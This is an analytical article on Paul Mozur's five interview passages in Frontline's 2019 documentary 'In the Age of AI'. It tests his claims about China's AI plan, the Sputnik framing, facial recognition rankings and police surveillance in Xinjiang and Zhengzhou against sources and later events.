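# Paul Mozur in PBS Frontline's "In the Age of AI" (2019)

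## The film and Paul Mozur's five appearances in it

FRONTLINE's *In the Age of AI* (2019) is a documentary about artificial intelligence (AI), its effects on work and privacy, and the rivalry over it between the United States and China. The Boston station WGBH produces FRONTLINE, the investigative documentary series of the American public broadcaster PBS. PBS first broadcast the film, which runs for 1 hour 54 minutes, on 5 November 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. David Fanning and Neil Docherty wrote, produced and directed it, and Will Lyman narrates. They interviewed Paul Mozur, then a technology reporter for The New York Times in China, among others. He speaks five times, always about China.

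In 2020 the film was one of five Emmy nominees for Outstanding Business and Economic Documentary. The award went to *The Myth of the Medallion*, an episode of the series *The Weekly*. AI4K12 lists the film in a catalogue of classroom resources on AI, as suitable for high-school pupils and older.

Fanning and Docherty begin in Seoul in March 2016, where AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program for the ancient Chinese board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The narrator then announces five stories. The first is about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its guide is Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google China and now invests in start-ups from Beijing. The second is about the technology's promise, and shows a truck driving itself along Interstate 10 and researchers in Boston training software to predict breast cancer from mammograms. The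 third is about work, and covers a trucker's family in Michigan, a car plant where about 700 people do what 7,500 once did, and a dispute over whether AI will destroy jobs faster than earlier machines did. The fourth is about the data that Google, Facebook and other companies collect about their users, a business that the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism". The fifth returns to China to cover the state's own surveillance, its exports and the prospect of a world with two rival AI powers.

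### Deep learning

All of this depends on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. It lets a computer do a task without anyone writing out the rules. A programmer sets up a network of small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. The weights start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. The computer then works through examples with known answers, measures how far off its output is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network does well on new cases.

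The narrator loosely describes deep learning as something that "mimics the neural networks of the human brain". The early designers took the idea of connected units from nerve cells, but the computer is only multiplying and adding numbers. The film's examples are clearer. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, describes training on hundreds of thousands of images with known outcomes, from which the machine learns patterns of pixels that tend to come before a cancer. DeepMind's program for the video game Breakout was given a goal and learned by trial and error, with no answers to copy. After 100 games it could hit the ball, after 300 it played better than a person, and after 500 it had learned to tunnel up one side of the wall. AlphaGo used both methods, starting from a database of human games and then teaching itself.

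The film moves from Go to China through deep learning's need for large amounts of data. Kai-Fu Lee tells the directors that the amount of data matters more than how brilliant the researcher is, and that China may have ten times as much as the United States because of its mobile payments, food deliveries and shared bicycles. Lee invests in the companies that would profit if he were right. His argument also has a gap, because food delivery records help a computer predict what people will order but do little for a program that reads mammograms or plays Go.

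The use of AI relevant to Mozur's subject is facial recognition, which matches a face in an image to a stored identity or sorts faces by attributes such as age or ethnicity. It lets a computer search a crowd for people on a list and alert the police, whereas an ordinary camera network needs someone to watch the screens. Mozur relies on this difference in his last passage, and a viewer who misses it will think he is claiming more than he does.

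### Mozur in 2019

Mozur had covered the business and politics of technology in Asia for nearly five years when the film came out, going by a New York Times staff memo reprinted in *Mozur named global tech correspondent at NY Times* (Roush, 2023). In 2018 he reported on how Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread disinformation, as part of a package of stories that won George Polk and Gerald Loeb awards for journalism. In 2019 he worked with the paper's China team on a series about surveillance and mass internment in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people. The series was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. He also covered racial profiling by Chinese police cameras and the spread of Chinese surveillance tools to South America, according to *Paul Mozur* (Bayes Centre, 2021), a notice for a university talk.

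Mozur had already reported on most of what he discusses in the film, and he was still working from Shanghai. China expelled him and several other American journalists in 2020, so anything he says in the film about daily life under surveillance cameras predates his expulsion.

### The five passages

FRONTLINE has published a full transcript, in which Mozur speaks about 450 words, or roughly three minutes of a film that runs nearly two hours. He appears twice in the opening story, about China's plan, and three times in the closing story.

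| | What the film has just shown | Mozur's point | Who speaks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orville Schell, a China scholar, remembers the country in 1975; the narrator traces its progress to the Go match | AlphaGo woke the Chinese government up: AI was critical and China had to catch up | Xi Jinping, in footage of a speech |
| 2 | The Chinese company Megvii demonstrates its facial recognition; customers in Beijing pay at KFC with their faces | Chinese firms have been catching up for years, and in facial recognition they are starting to pull ahead | The narrator, on cameras that catch jaywalkers in Shenzhen |
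| 3 | Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley, describes a plan for cameras in every village; the narrator moves on to security trade fairs | Screens that read faces fill the fairs, after being rare two or three years earlier, and government spending is a big part of the reason | Xiao Qiang, on China as a "total surveillance state" |
| 4 | The Xinjiang segment ends; the narrator introduces the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending for and building infrastructure abroad | The spending is an attempt to gain political leverage around the world | The narrator, on Xi's visit to Senegal in 2018 |
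| 5 | Chinese contractors have built a stadium in Senegal, and Beijing offers help with "maintaining social stability" | Chinese companies sell camera systems along with dams and loans, so far mostly cameras that police watch by hand | Amy Webb, a futurist, on 58 countries joining China's "vision of artificial intelligence" |

Interview clips like these are good evidence that Mozur said the words before November 2019, but weaker evidence for much else. The transcript leaves out the interviewer's questions and the recording dates, and it doesn't show where an editor may have joined two answers.

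The missing dates make some statements in the film hard to interpret. Kai-Fu Lee says that China began its big push "only 2 1/2 years ago", with the Lee Sedol match, which puts his remark in about autumn 2018. Some of the interviews were therefore about a year old at broadcast. When Mozur says that face-reading screens were rare "two or three years ago", he could mean 2015 or 2017, a significant difference in a market growing that fast.

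In the first passage, Mozur gives his view of what the government concluded from AlphaGo, beginning with "I think". Just before that, the narrator makes a much bigger causal claim, that China's "extraordinary progress" goes back to the game. Mozur does not say this, and checking even his smaller claim would require looking at the history of China's AI policy. He calls the episode a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked Washington into a large national effort. Kai-Fu Lee uses the same phrase near the end of the film, and FRONTLINE (2019) refers in its press release to "what's been called" the Sputnik moment. The phrase was clearly in circulation, so its use by two interviewees should not count as two independent observations.

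The gap is widest in the fifth passage. Mozur says there that the exported systems are "not the kind of high-level AI stuff yet" and describes control rooms where police look at camera feeds. He acts out a sales pitch with a price of $300 million but does not say which country paid it. Immediately afterwards, Webb says that 58 countries are starting to plug into China's version of AI and that a "Bamboo Curtain" is going up. Nicholas Thompson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, then worries that the world will split in two. The film presents these statements as one argument, but only Webb and Thompson make the forecast. Mozur talks about cameras and loans, based on work such as his investigation in Ecuador, and his remark that the systems are not yet high-level AI counts against what Webb says next.

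### The Xinjiang segment

Mozur does not speak in the Xinjiang segment, but it comes between his third and fourth passages, so it is easy to misremember him as one of its sources. The narrator calls the region "the test lab for the surveillance state" and describes an AI system that, the government claims, can predict who is prone to terrorism. The witnesses are Sophie Richardson, then China director of Human Rights Watch, and Nury Turkel, a Uyghur lawyer and activist, who appears at a demonstration in Washington. Nobody speaks from inside the region. Two weeks after the broadcast, Taddonio (2019) returned to the subject for FRONTLINE in *How China's Government Is Using AI on Its Uighur Muslim Population*, quoting Richardson and Turkel from the film alongside documents that The New York Times had just published.

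Mozur is absent here, although he had given a television interview on this subject six months earlier, Amanpour and Company's *Paul Mozur on How China is Using Tech Against its Own People* (2019). He told Christiane Amanpour that technology had reworked "the entire world of the place", and he listed checkpoints, DNA samples, and scans of faces and irises. He said outsiders had to guess at the government's goals because officials had first denied that the camps existed and then called them vocational training centres. He thought the government wanted to change Uyghur culture fundamentally and in some ways to stamp it out.

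That interview is also a useful companion to the film because the published text includes Amanpour's questions and Mozur's answers run for several paragraphs, so a reader can see what prompted him and where he hedged. It covers policing and Xinjiang, which helps with his second and third passages, but it does not help with AlphaGo or the Belt and Road.

The reason Fanning and Docherty left Mozur out of the segment is unknown. They may have wanted people who speak for the victims, or they may have asked him about Xinjiang and cut his answers for time. The film's statements about the camps should not be cited as Mozur's, and his absence from the segment is not evidence of what he thought.

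### The production team in China

Much of the opening story was shot in China, including scenes of a self-driving car on a Beijing ring road, a lending company's offices and crowds on the Shanghai waterfront. The credits list a separate production team for China, with a consultant, a field producer, camera crew and two production managers. The last line of that list reads "Sponsor: Chinese Association for Radio, Film & TV".

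FRONTLINE does not explain there what the sponsor did. The association could have given money, but it is missing from the film's funding statement, which lists public television stations, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, several other donors and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. It could also have been a local host that helped with permissions. For short reporting trips, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks foreign crews for a detailed programme and an invitation letter. But the letter has to come from the interviewee, so this requirement does not explain the credit either.

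Even the sponsor's identity is a little uncertain. It may well be the Chinese Association for Radio, Film and TV Exchanges, founded in 1993, but that name is one word longer than the one in the credits, and no source confirms that they are the same organisation. CAFF & CATF's *The Chinese Association for Radio, Film and TV Exchanges* (2024), a profile on a film festival's website, describes the association as a non-profit body of broadcasters and film companies that serves its members, the industry and the government, and lists increasing the influence of Chinese culture overseas among its aims.

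There is no evidence that the sponsor had a say in the film, and WGBH states in the credits that it is solely responsible for the content. The film also includes Richardson's accusation that the Chinese authorities are detaining up to a million Turkic Muslims without any legal basis, which a sponsor that controlled the edit would probably have cut. The credits do not show whether the arrangement affected which companies and streets the crew could film.

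## AlphaGo, China's 2017 plan and the contest with the United States

Mozur's first passage is about national pride as well as technology. In his view, the Chinese government felt that it could not have "a foreign company showing us up at our own game". He then adds, in FRONTLINE's transcript, "So we called it 'the Sputnik moment'". By "we" he presumably means The New York Times, because he had used the phrase there two years earlier.

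### Where the phrase came from

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). Mozur (2017) reported on it for the Times in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* and attributed the Sputnik comparison to two unnamed professors who had advised the government.

Other writers took the phrase from him. Axios (2017) and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a long Oxford University study of Chinese AI policy, both credited the Times. All three accounts of the comparison therefore rely on the same two anonymous people, who were well placed to know but had worked on the plan and had some reason to present it as historic.

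AlphaGo played two famous matches, and people who use the phrase disagree about which one was the shock. It beat Lee Sedol in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Between 23 and 27 May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player ranked first in the world. Mozur's article came out eight weeks after the second match. In a summary of it, the news site Quartz reported the professors as saying that "these Go defeats", in the plural, had played a role. Fanning and Docherty apply the phrase only to the Seoul match. Kai-Fu Lee does the same near the end of the film, but in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) he applies it to Ke Jie's defeat. The difference matters because officials had already been working on a national AI strategy for months before the Ke Jie match.

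### Did AlphaGo lead to the plan?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2015 | The State Council makes AI one of eleven areas in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| July 2015 | Three senior engineers discuss a programme they call "AI 2.0" |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of AI 2.0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The AI 2.0 study begins, and its team decides to propose a national programme |
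| May 2016 | Four government agencies issue a three-year AI plan; the AI 2.0 team submits its proposal |
| 17 July 2016 | The team hears the central leadership's response |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI 2.0 to its list of research "megaprojects" |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes the 2017 plan |

AI was already Chinese government policy before AlphaGo played in Seoul. "Internet Plus" was a programme for using the internet in industries from farming to energy. AI is the last of its eleven areas in *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan* (2015), translated by DigiChina, a project that follows Chinese technology policy. The State Council still had quite specific aims for AI: computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning, databases of images and speech for training,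 and a few companies able to lead the world.

The three-year plan of May 2016 came soon after the match, but the agencies described it as a way to carry out the 2015 policy, according to *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They aimed for parity with the rest of the world by 2018.

The most detailed account of how the 2017 plan came about is in a set of lecture slides, Wu (2019), *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (roughly, "Convergence across disciplines drives AI innovation"). It begins in July 2015, when the engineers Xu Kuangdi, Zhou Ji and Pan Yunhe discussed AI 2.0. Wu Fei and Pan are both computer scientists at Zhejiang University, so Wu may be inclined to give his colleague's idea an early date. But the academy's approval in December 2015 was a formal act with a specific date, eleven weeks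 before the first game in Seoul.

Events after the match are better evidence for Mozur's claim. The study's launch meeting took place on 22 March 2016, a week after Lee Sedol's last game. There the team took a senior figure's advice to produce useful results along the way, and decided to ask the government for a major national programme. It submitted the proposal in mid-May and met in Shanghai two months later to study the central leadership's written response. The study itself did not pass its final review until April 2018. AlphaGo would help explain how an academic project reached the top of the government in four months, although Wu does not mention the match in his chronology.

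At a conference in Beijing in August 2016, the AI scientist Tan Tieniu called for a long-term plan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) reported. By 1 September, almost nine months before Ke Jie lost, the science ministry had commissioned the engineering academy to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016).

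In July 2016, after Lee Sedol's defeat, the Chinese government announced fifteen research megaprojects in fields such as quantum communication and neuroscience. AI was not among them, and officials added it seven months later, as Ding points out. This counts against a sudden awakening, because AI would probably have made the first list if the defeat had alarmed the whole government.

The Sputnik story may also be mostly a tidy way of describing committee work after the fact. In the plan itself, the State Council gave a different reason for acting, which was that the major developed countries were issuing their own AI strategies. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a brief by the plan's translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) see a role for the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could regain some by tying AI to its other programmes. Chinese technology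 giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich (2018) in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

AlphaGo seems to have sped up a process that was already under way. The professors' testimony and the pace of events after March 2016 both suggest that it helped a proposal from engineers get the leadership's attention, though how much time it saved is unknown. Mozur's "kind of woke up" is a little strong for a government that had asked for deep-learning clusters eight months earlier, but it is defensible. The narrator's claim that China's "extraordinary progress" goes back to the game cannot be justified.

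Mozur's remark about pride also has some support. Axios reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, which is consistent with the government not wanting its citizens to watch a foreign company humiliate a national champion. But the company was Google, whose search engine China already blocked, and that alone may explain the decision.

### What the plan promised

According to the narrator, China would catch up with the United States by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives all three steps of the plan.

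| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world; China is the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

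The film gets the plan's 2030 date right but puts the date for catching up five years too late. The narrator also leaves out the monetary targets, which make up much of the plan. Ding calculated, from a market research firm's estimate of the core industry's size in 2017, that the 2020 target alone implied tenfold growth in three years.

The comparison with Sputnik fails here. The American response to Sputnik led to the Moon landing, a single goal that anyone could check, but Rogier Creemers writes in his brief with colleagues that the Chinese plan is "not a moonshot." He likens it to a list for Santa, with little on how to reach the objectives except by spending. He also warns against dismissing it, because officials had used real political capital to get it written and would put real resources behind it.

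The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and was behind in high-end chips. It listed speech and image recognition, a huge market and "massive data resources" among the country's strengths.

Just after Mozur's passage, the film cuts to Xi Jinping saying that the beginning is the most difficult part. The narrator says that in 2017 Xi "announced the government's bold new plans to an audience of foreign diplomats", and a second clip shows Xi mentioning AI. Both clips come from *President Xi's speech at opening of Belt and Road forum* (Xi, 2017), which he gave in Beijing on 14 May 2017, nine days before Ke Jie's first game and two months before the State Council published the plan. Xi was referring to the difficult beginning of the Belt and Road Initiative. In the passage that the film uses, he named AI once, alongside nanotechnology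 and quantum computing, as a field in which the participating countries should cooperate, and he set no date for catching up with another country. The editing presents a speech about cooperation as the announcement of a contest. Mozur was not responsible for the editing, but a viewer will naturally take the footage as confirmation of what he has just said.

### Two superpowers and the new Saudi Arabia

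In the film's first minutes, the narrator warns that AI will "divide the world into two AI superpowers". Near the end he says that two already dominate it, and credits the idea to Kai-Fu Lee's book. The language is older than the book. Two weeks after the plan came out, CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017), an article on a Washington think-tank's website, already described both a Sputnik moment for China and a battle to become the first "AI superpower".

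The argument that China might win rests on Lee's point about data. By his count, China has 50 times the mobile payments of the United States and 300 times the shared bicycle rides, and if data is the new oil, he concludes, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". In an article about his book, Newsweek (2019) explained that researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada had done nearly all the important early work on deep learning, and that the next stage depended on data and the computing power to process it. The magazine took the computing power for granted because an average smartphone has more of it than the computers that helped to land people on the Moon. That comparison is true but irrelevant to how much computing power it takes to train a large model.

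Ding had tested the data argument a year before the film. He divided AI capability into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. He estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver and averaged the four shares into an index. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to score equally. He called the index a first cut, and its proxies are rough, but it shows how heavily Lee's argument relies on data.

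Data also transfers less easily from one market to another than oil does. Creemers and colleagues observe that a Chinese company could build the best Chinese-language software in the world and still have nothing to sell in other languages. Ding adds that Chinese restrictions on data give domestic firms an advantage at home but make it harder to pool data across borders.

The large language models that came to dominate the field after 2022 weakened Lee's case further. They are trained mostly on text, much of it from the public web, where a company in any country can collect it.

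Lee, a main witness in the film, has a large stake in its subject. His firm, Sinovation, had made about 40 investments in AI, including an early one in the facial recognition company Megvii, which the US government later blacklisted. The narrator acknowledges that Lee makes a great deal of money from AI, has reduced his stake in Megvii and avoids criticising the Chinese government. But no one in the film disputes the data argument.

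Orville Schell covers the political side. He says colleagues who once thought continued American engagement with China would slowly bring the two systems together now think they are moving apart. He had seen this change of mind among American China specialists at first hand, and it turned out to be a good guide to policy. Once two countries see each other as antagonists, he says, technology becomes something to "sequester". Lee, by contrast, accepts that there are two superpowers but thinks they should work together to make AI a force for good. The film gives his hope a few sentences and no example of such cooperation.

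### Is it a race?

Scholars were objecting to the race framing before Fanning and Docherty adopted it. Ding lists "China is winning the AI arms race" among four myths about Chinese policy, partly because of his index and partly because the Chinese government may define winning differently. He also rejects the idea of a single national effort. Ministries, local governments, private companies and university laboratories pursue their own interests, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its 2017 plan.

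Creemers and colleagues question whether one country can "lead in AI", because AI covers many technologies that need different inputs and much of the work crosses borders. Creemers adds that foreigners tend to read Chinese plans for what they mean abroad, while the officials who write them worry mainly about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. He thinks it would be an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination.

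A good reply is that American commentators did not invent the rivalry, and part of the evidence comes from the same brief. Elsa Kania, another of the translators, argues there that China's leaders regard AI innovation as a core part of international competition. The plan's wording supports her. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition", aims for a "first-mover advantage", and sets a date for reaching the top. Ding himself found signs that Chinese officials use American AI strategy as their main reference point.

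The United States and China are competing hard over AI, as the critics' opponents say, but the critics are right that the two governments have different goals. The film would have lost little by saying so. Its makers preferred the simpler picture of a single race, which also makes the Go match a better opening.

### DeepSeek, chips and the gap in 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. R1 came close to the best American systems of the time, and DeepSeek published its weights so that anyone could run or adapt it. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", applying to the United States much the same image that Mozur had used for Beijing. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump spoke of a wake-up call for American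 industry.

Investors panicked because the model seemed cheap to train. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the price of the hardware. The company used about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China as a slower version of its best chip after the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The department restricted the H800 as well a year later.

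DeepSeek therefore complicates both sides' arguments over export controls. Its engineers showed how much they could do with inferior chips, but they had those chips only because the first version of the rules allowed their sale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Trump administration stopped sales of another chip made for China, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

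Lee's argument leaves out this constraint. A country can have ten times the data and still fall behind if it cannot buy or make enough processors to learn from it. The narrator does mention that Chinese companies are "beginning to have difficulty accessing American technology", but the film treats this as a result of the trade war and never weighs it against the claim about Saudi Arabia. When the film came out, the State Council's admission about high-end chips was two years old and available in English.

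In December 2026 the strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Such figures cover only released models, and they measure what the best model can do, not how many people and firms use AI.

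Chinese policy now focuses heavily on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which promotes AI across all industries and stresses the value of open-source models, according to CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). This approach suits a country with strong engineers, a vast market and too few advanced chips. It also supports Ding's suggestion that Beijing might define winning in its own way. In model quality alone, China roughly met its goal for 2025, with some technologies among the world's best, and has four years left to meet its 2030 goal.

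## Facial recognition, police surveillance and Xinjiang

In his second passage, Mozur names facial recognition as one of the first technologies in which Chinese companies were starting to surpass the rest of the world. This claim is easier to check than most claims about who leads in AI, because the US government regularly tests facial recognition software and publishes the results.

### Were Chinese companies ahead?

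The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs two tests of facial recognition software. In the one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone or a passport gate does. In the one-to-many test, the software searches a database for a face, as the police do. Developers from any country can submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs that are mostly hidden from them.

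In the one-to-one test of June 2018, the Shanghai start-up Yitu came first for the second year in a row, a Chinese state research institute in Shenzhen came second and Megvii, another Chinese developer, came fifth, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*.

The one-to-many test is closer to what Mozur was talking about, and its results are more mixed. The software can miss someone who is in the database or raise a false alarm by matching someone who isn't. Police can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but then they miss more people. The table gives the share of people missed in a database of 12 million, as reported in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, and its update, NIST's *FRVT* (2019).

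| Developer | Top result wrong, June 2018 | Top result wrong, October 2018 | Missed at one false alarm per 1,000 searches, June 2018 | Same, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (US) | 0.45% | 0.52% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| Yitu (China) | 0.55% | 0.55% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| NEC (Japan) | 3.20% | 0.31% | 20.0% | 5.8% |

The strict setting is the relevant one for street cameras, because nobody has time to review every face. Even at this setting, a camera that checked 100,000 innocent passers-by a day would raise about 100 false alarms. In June 2018 the Shenzhen institute had the lowest miss rate at this setting, 10.7%, with Yitu second. By October NEC led on both measures, and NIST published that result two months before the broadcast.

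Mozur's claim was therefore right for mid-2018 and debatable by the time viewers heard it. One result still supported it. On rougher photographs taken by journalists and amateurs, with one false alarm allowed per 100 searches, Yitu missed 30.6% of people, Microsoft 34.4% and NEC 38.0%. Street footage is probably more like those photographs than like police mugshots. But Yitu still missed almost a third of people, which is a reason to doubt the film's portrayal of the cameras as all-seeing.

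Chinese companies then pulled further ahead, taking seven of the top ten places in the one-to-one test of August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. The field has since become crowded, and no country has a clear lead now. Perala (2024) reported high places for companies from the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, with the American company Paravision the only Western one in the top five. In 2026 the Chinese company CloudWalk was still among the most accurate in the one-to-one test, alongside Paravision and others, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the one-to-many test.

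### Government money and government data

In the third passage, about security trade fairs full of screens that read people's faces, Mozur says that "a big part of it is government spending". His reporting from the previous year supports this. In *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams*, Mozur (2018) quotes a forecast that Chinese buyers would soon take more than three-quarters of all servers designed to search video for faces. The Ministry of Public Security also set aside billions of dollars for two camera programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes.

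Trade fairs made AI surveillance look more widespread than it was, though. Shen Xinyang, the chief technology officer of a company that sold facial recognition systems to airports, told a conference in May 2018 that AI was still a "very insignificant portion" of the public security market. Private investors were also important to the industry. SenseTime raised $620 million that spring, and Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) put its value at $4.5 billion or more.

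The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have studied how police contracts affect these companies. Yang and Yuchtman presented the work at a July 2022 panel where Mozur was one of the commentators. CSIS, a Washington think-tank, published the transcript as *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022). The economists linked about 8,000 Chinese facial recognition companies to about 3 million government contracts, of which about 10,000 were purchases of AI by local police. They also used the register in which Chinese companies must list new software and data on about 10,000 episodes of unrest since 2014.

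They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. Purchases rose substantially in the quarter after an episode of unrest but not in the quarters before it, so the police seem to have been buying in response.

Then the economists asked whether the purchases reduce later unrest. This is harder to test, because a calm city may simply have fewer grievances. They used the weather, since people protest more on fine days whatever their grievances. Fine weather led to less unrest in places where police had already bought a lot of AI than in places where they had bought little, while purchases by other government offices made no such difference. But police bought better cameras at the same time, so the software may not account for the whole effect.

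The last test is the most relevant to Mozur's claim. After a company won its first government contract, it began producing more software for both government and commercial customers, and it became more likely to export. Yang saw no such rise before the contract. The economists explain the rise by arguing that a contract brings data as well as money. A company that analyses police video can use the same faces to improve a product for shops.

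This is good support for "a big part", and it adds that access to police data may be as valuable as the payment, which Mozur doesn't mention in the film. It does not show how much of the whole boom came from the state. Paul Triolo, another panellist, was surprised by the figure of 8,000 companies, because about eight dominate the business. He also thought the period of rapid investment in facial recognition was probably over.

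### Megvii and the blacklist

Megvii, which three young graduates founded in 2011, is the company the film shows most closely. A vice-president demonstrates how its software recognises a face in a tenth of a second and guesses the director's age to within months. The software looks like a consumer product, and the narrator mentions the company's police connection only about an hour later.

In October 2019, a month before the broadcast, the US Commerce Department put Megvii and seven other Chinese companies on its Entity List, which restricts American companies from selling technology to them. The department accused them of helping to repress Muslims in Xinjiang. In *By Taking Aim at Chinese Tech Firms, President Trump Signals a Strategy*, Mozur and Wong (2019) described the United States as the first major government to punish China for the crackdown. Megvii called the decision a misunderstanding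 of the company and its technology.

According to Triolo, who had dealt with Megvii, the company was about to sell shares in Hong Kong when it was blacklisted. It cut back its work in Xinjiang, began appointing an ethics board and tried unsuccessfully to get off the list. He asked whether Washington wanted to change such companies or punish them, since a company that cannot get off the list has little reason to change. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* noted that SenseTime had sold its 51% stake in a Xinjiang policing venture by April 2019, before the blacklisting. But its partner bought the stake and kept the business going, so the sale probably changed little for the people under surveillance.

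### What Mozur had found by 2019

Mozur's July 2018 article is as much about the weaknesses of Chinese surveillance as its reach. Police in Zhengzhou, a city in central China, showed off glasses with built-in facial recognition, but these worked only if the target stood still for several seconds. An executive told Mozur that the national watch list had 20 to 30 million people, too many for the software of the time. At a crossing in Xiangyang, a big screen showed jaywalkers' faces to shame them, but the pictures were at least five or six days old and staff still matched them to names by hand.

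The film is less careful. The narrator says that jaywalkers in Shenzhen "can be instantly fined", which happened in at least one case but was not the general rule. In that case, a Shenzhen officer used a phone to photograph Agnes Ouyang, identified her within moments and gave her a ticket for about $3. The narrator also cites a projection of over 600 million cameras by 2020, about twice the figure analysts gave Mozur.

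People obey facial recognition even when it doesn't work, which is the best reason not to dismiss it. The Zhengzhou police told Mozur about a heroin smuggler who confessed after officers took out facial recognition glasses and said the glasses would reveal everything. Because the police benefit from exaggerating what the technology can do, official success stories are poor evidence that it works.

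In April 2019 Mozur reported that Chinese police were using facial recognition software to pick out Uyghurs. Engineers train such software to sort new faces by giving it thousands of photographs labelled "Uyghur" or "not Uyghur". In the central city of Sanmenxia, a camera system ran more than 500,000 identity checks on residents in about a month. Each record had an ethnicity field, which the software set to 1, meaning Uyghur, 2,834 times. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the Times series reprints the article.

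That is about 0.6% of the attempts. Nobody outside the police knows how many of those guesses were correct, and one resident can account for many attempts by passing a camera repeatedly. In a city with few Uyghurs, even a very small error rate would make most of the flags wrong. But being flagged already harms an innocent person, whether or not the flag is correct.

According to procurement documents, almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such software since 2018. The documents don't show whether the police got it working, but the Sanmenxia database proves that at least one system was running. Mozur also had five anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the systems. Megvii told him it was concerned about people's well-being, "not about monitoring groups". SenseTime said the teams it had asked knew nothing of any profiling.

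### Matching faces to phones in Zhengzhou

The most detailed example came six weeks after the broadcast, from Mozur and Krolik (2019), in *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers*. In April 2019 police installed four cameras and two white boxes at the gates of an apartment complex in Zhengzhou. The boxes were IMSI catchers, devices that collect the identification codes of nearby phones. Over four days the system recorded:

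- more than 67,000 phones
- more than 23,000 images, from which it derived about 8,700 different faces
- about 3,000 matches between a phone and a face

The system matches a face to a phone by checking which phone is repeatedly nearby when that face appears. Suppose a camera records a woman leaving while the boxes pick up 40 phones. One is probably hers, but a single sighting isn't enough to identify it. If each of the other 39 has a one in ten chance of being nearby each time she appears again, about four will still match after the second sighting, and on average fewer than one after the third. Her own phone will match every time she carries it. The system can't separate the phones of a couple who always go out together, and it can't match a phone left at home.

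The system matched about 4.5% of the phones. This low rate doesn't necessarily mean it failed, since many of the phones presumably belonged to people who passed by once, often without being caught on camera. The share of faces matched to a phone could be as high as one in three. The matches varied in confidence, and the database does not show how many were correct. A correct match lets police identify a face, because Chinese phone numbers are registered under real names.

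Mozur and Krolik wrote that it was unclear how well police were using these tools or how effective the tools might be. A crew removed the equipment in November after the Times asked surveillance companies about it. In another complex, residents propped the doors open to avoid the face scanner.

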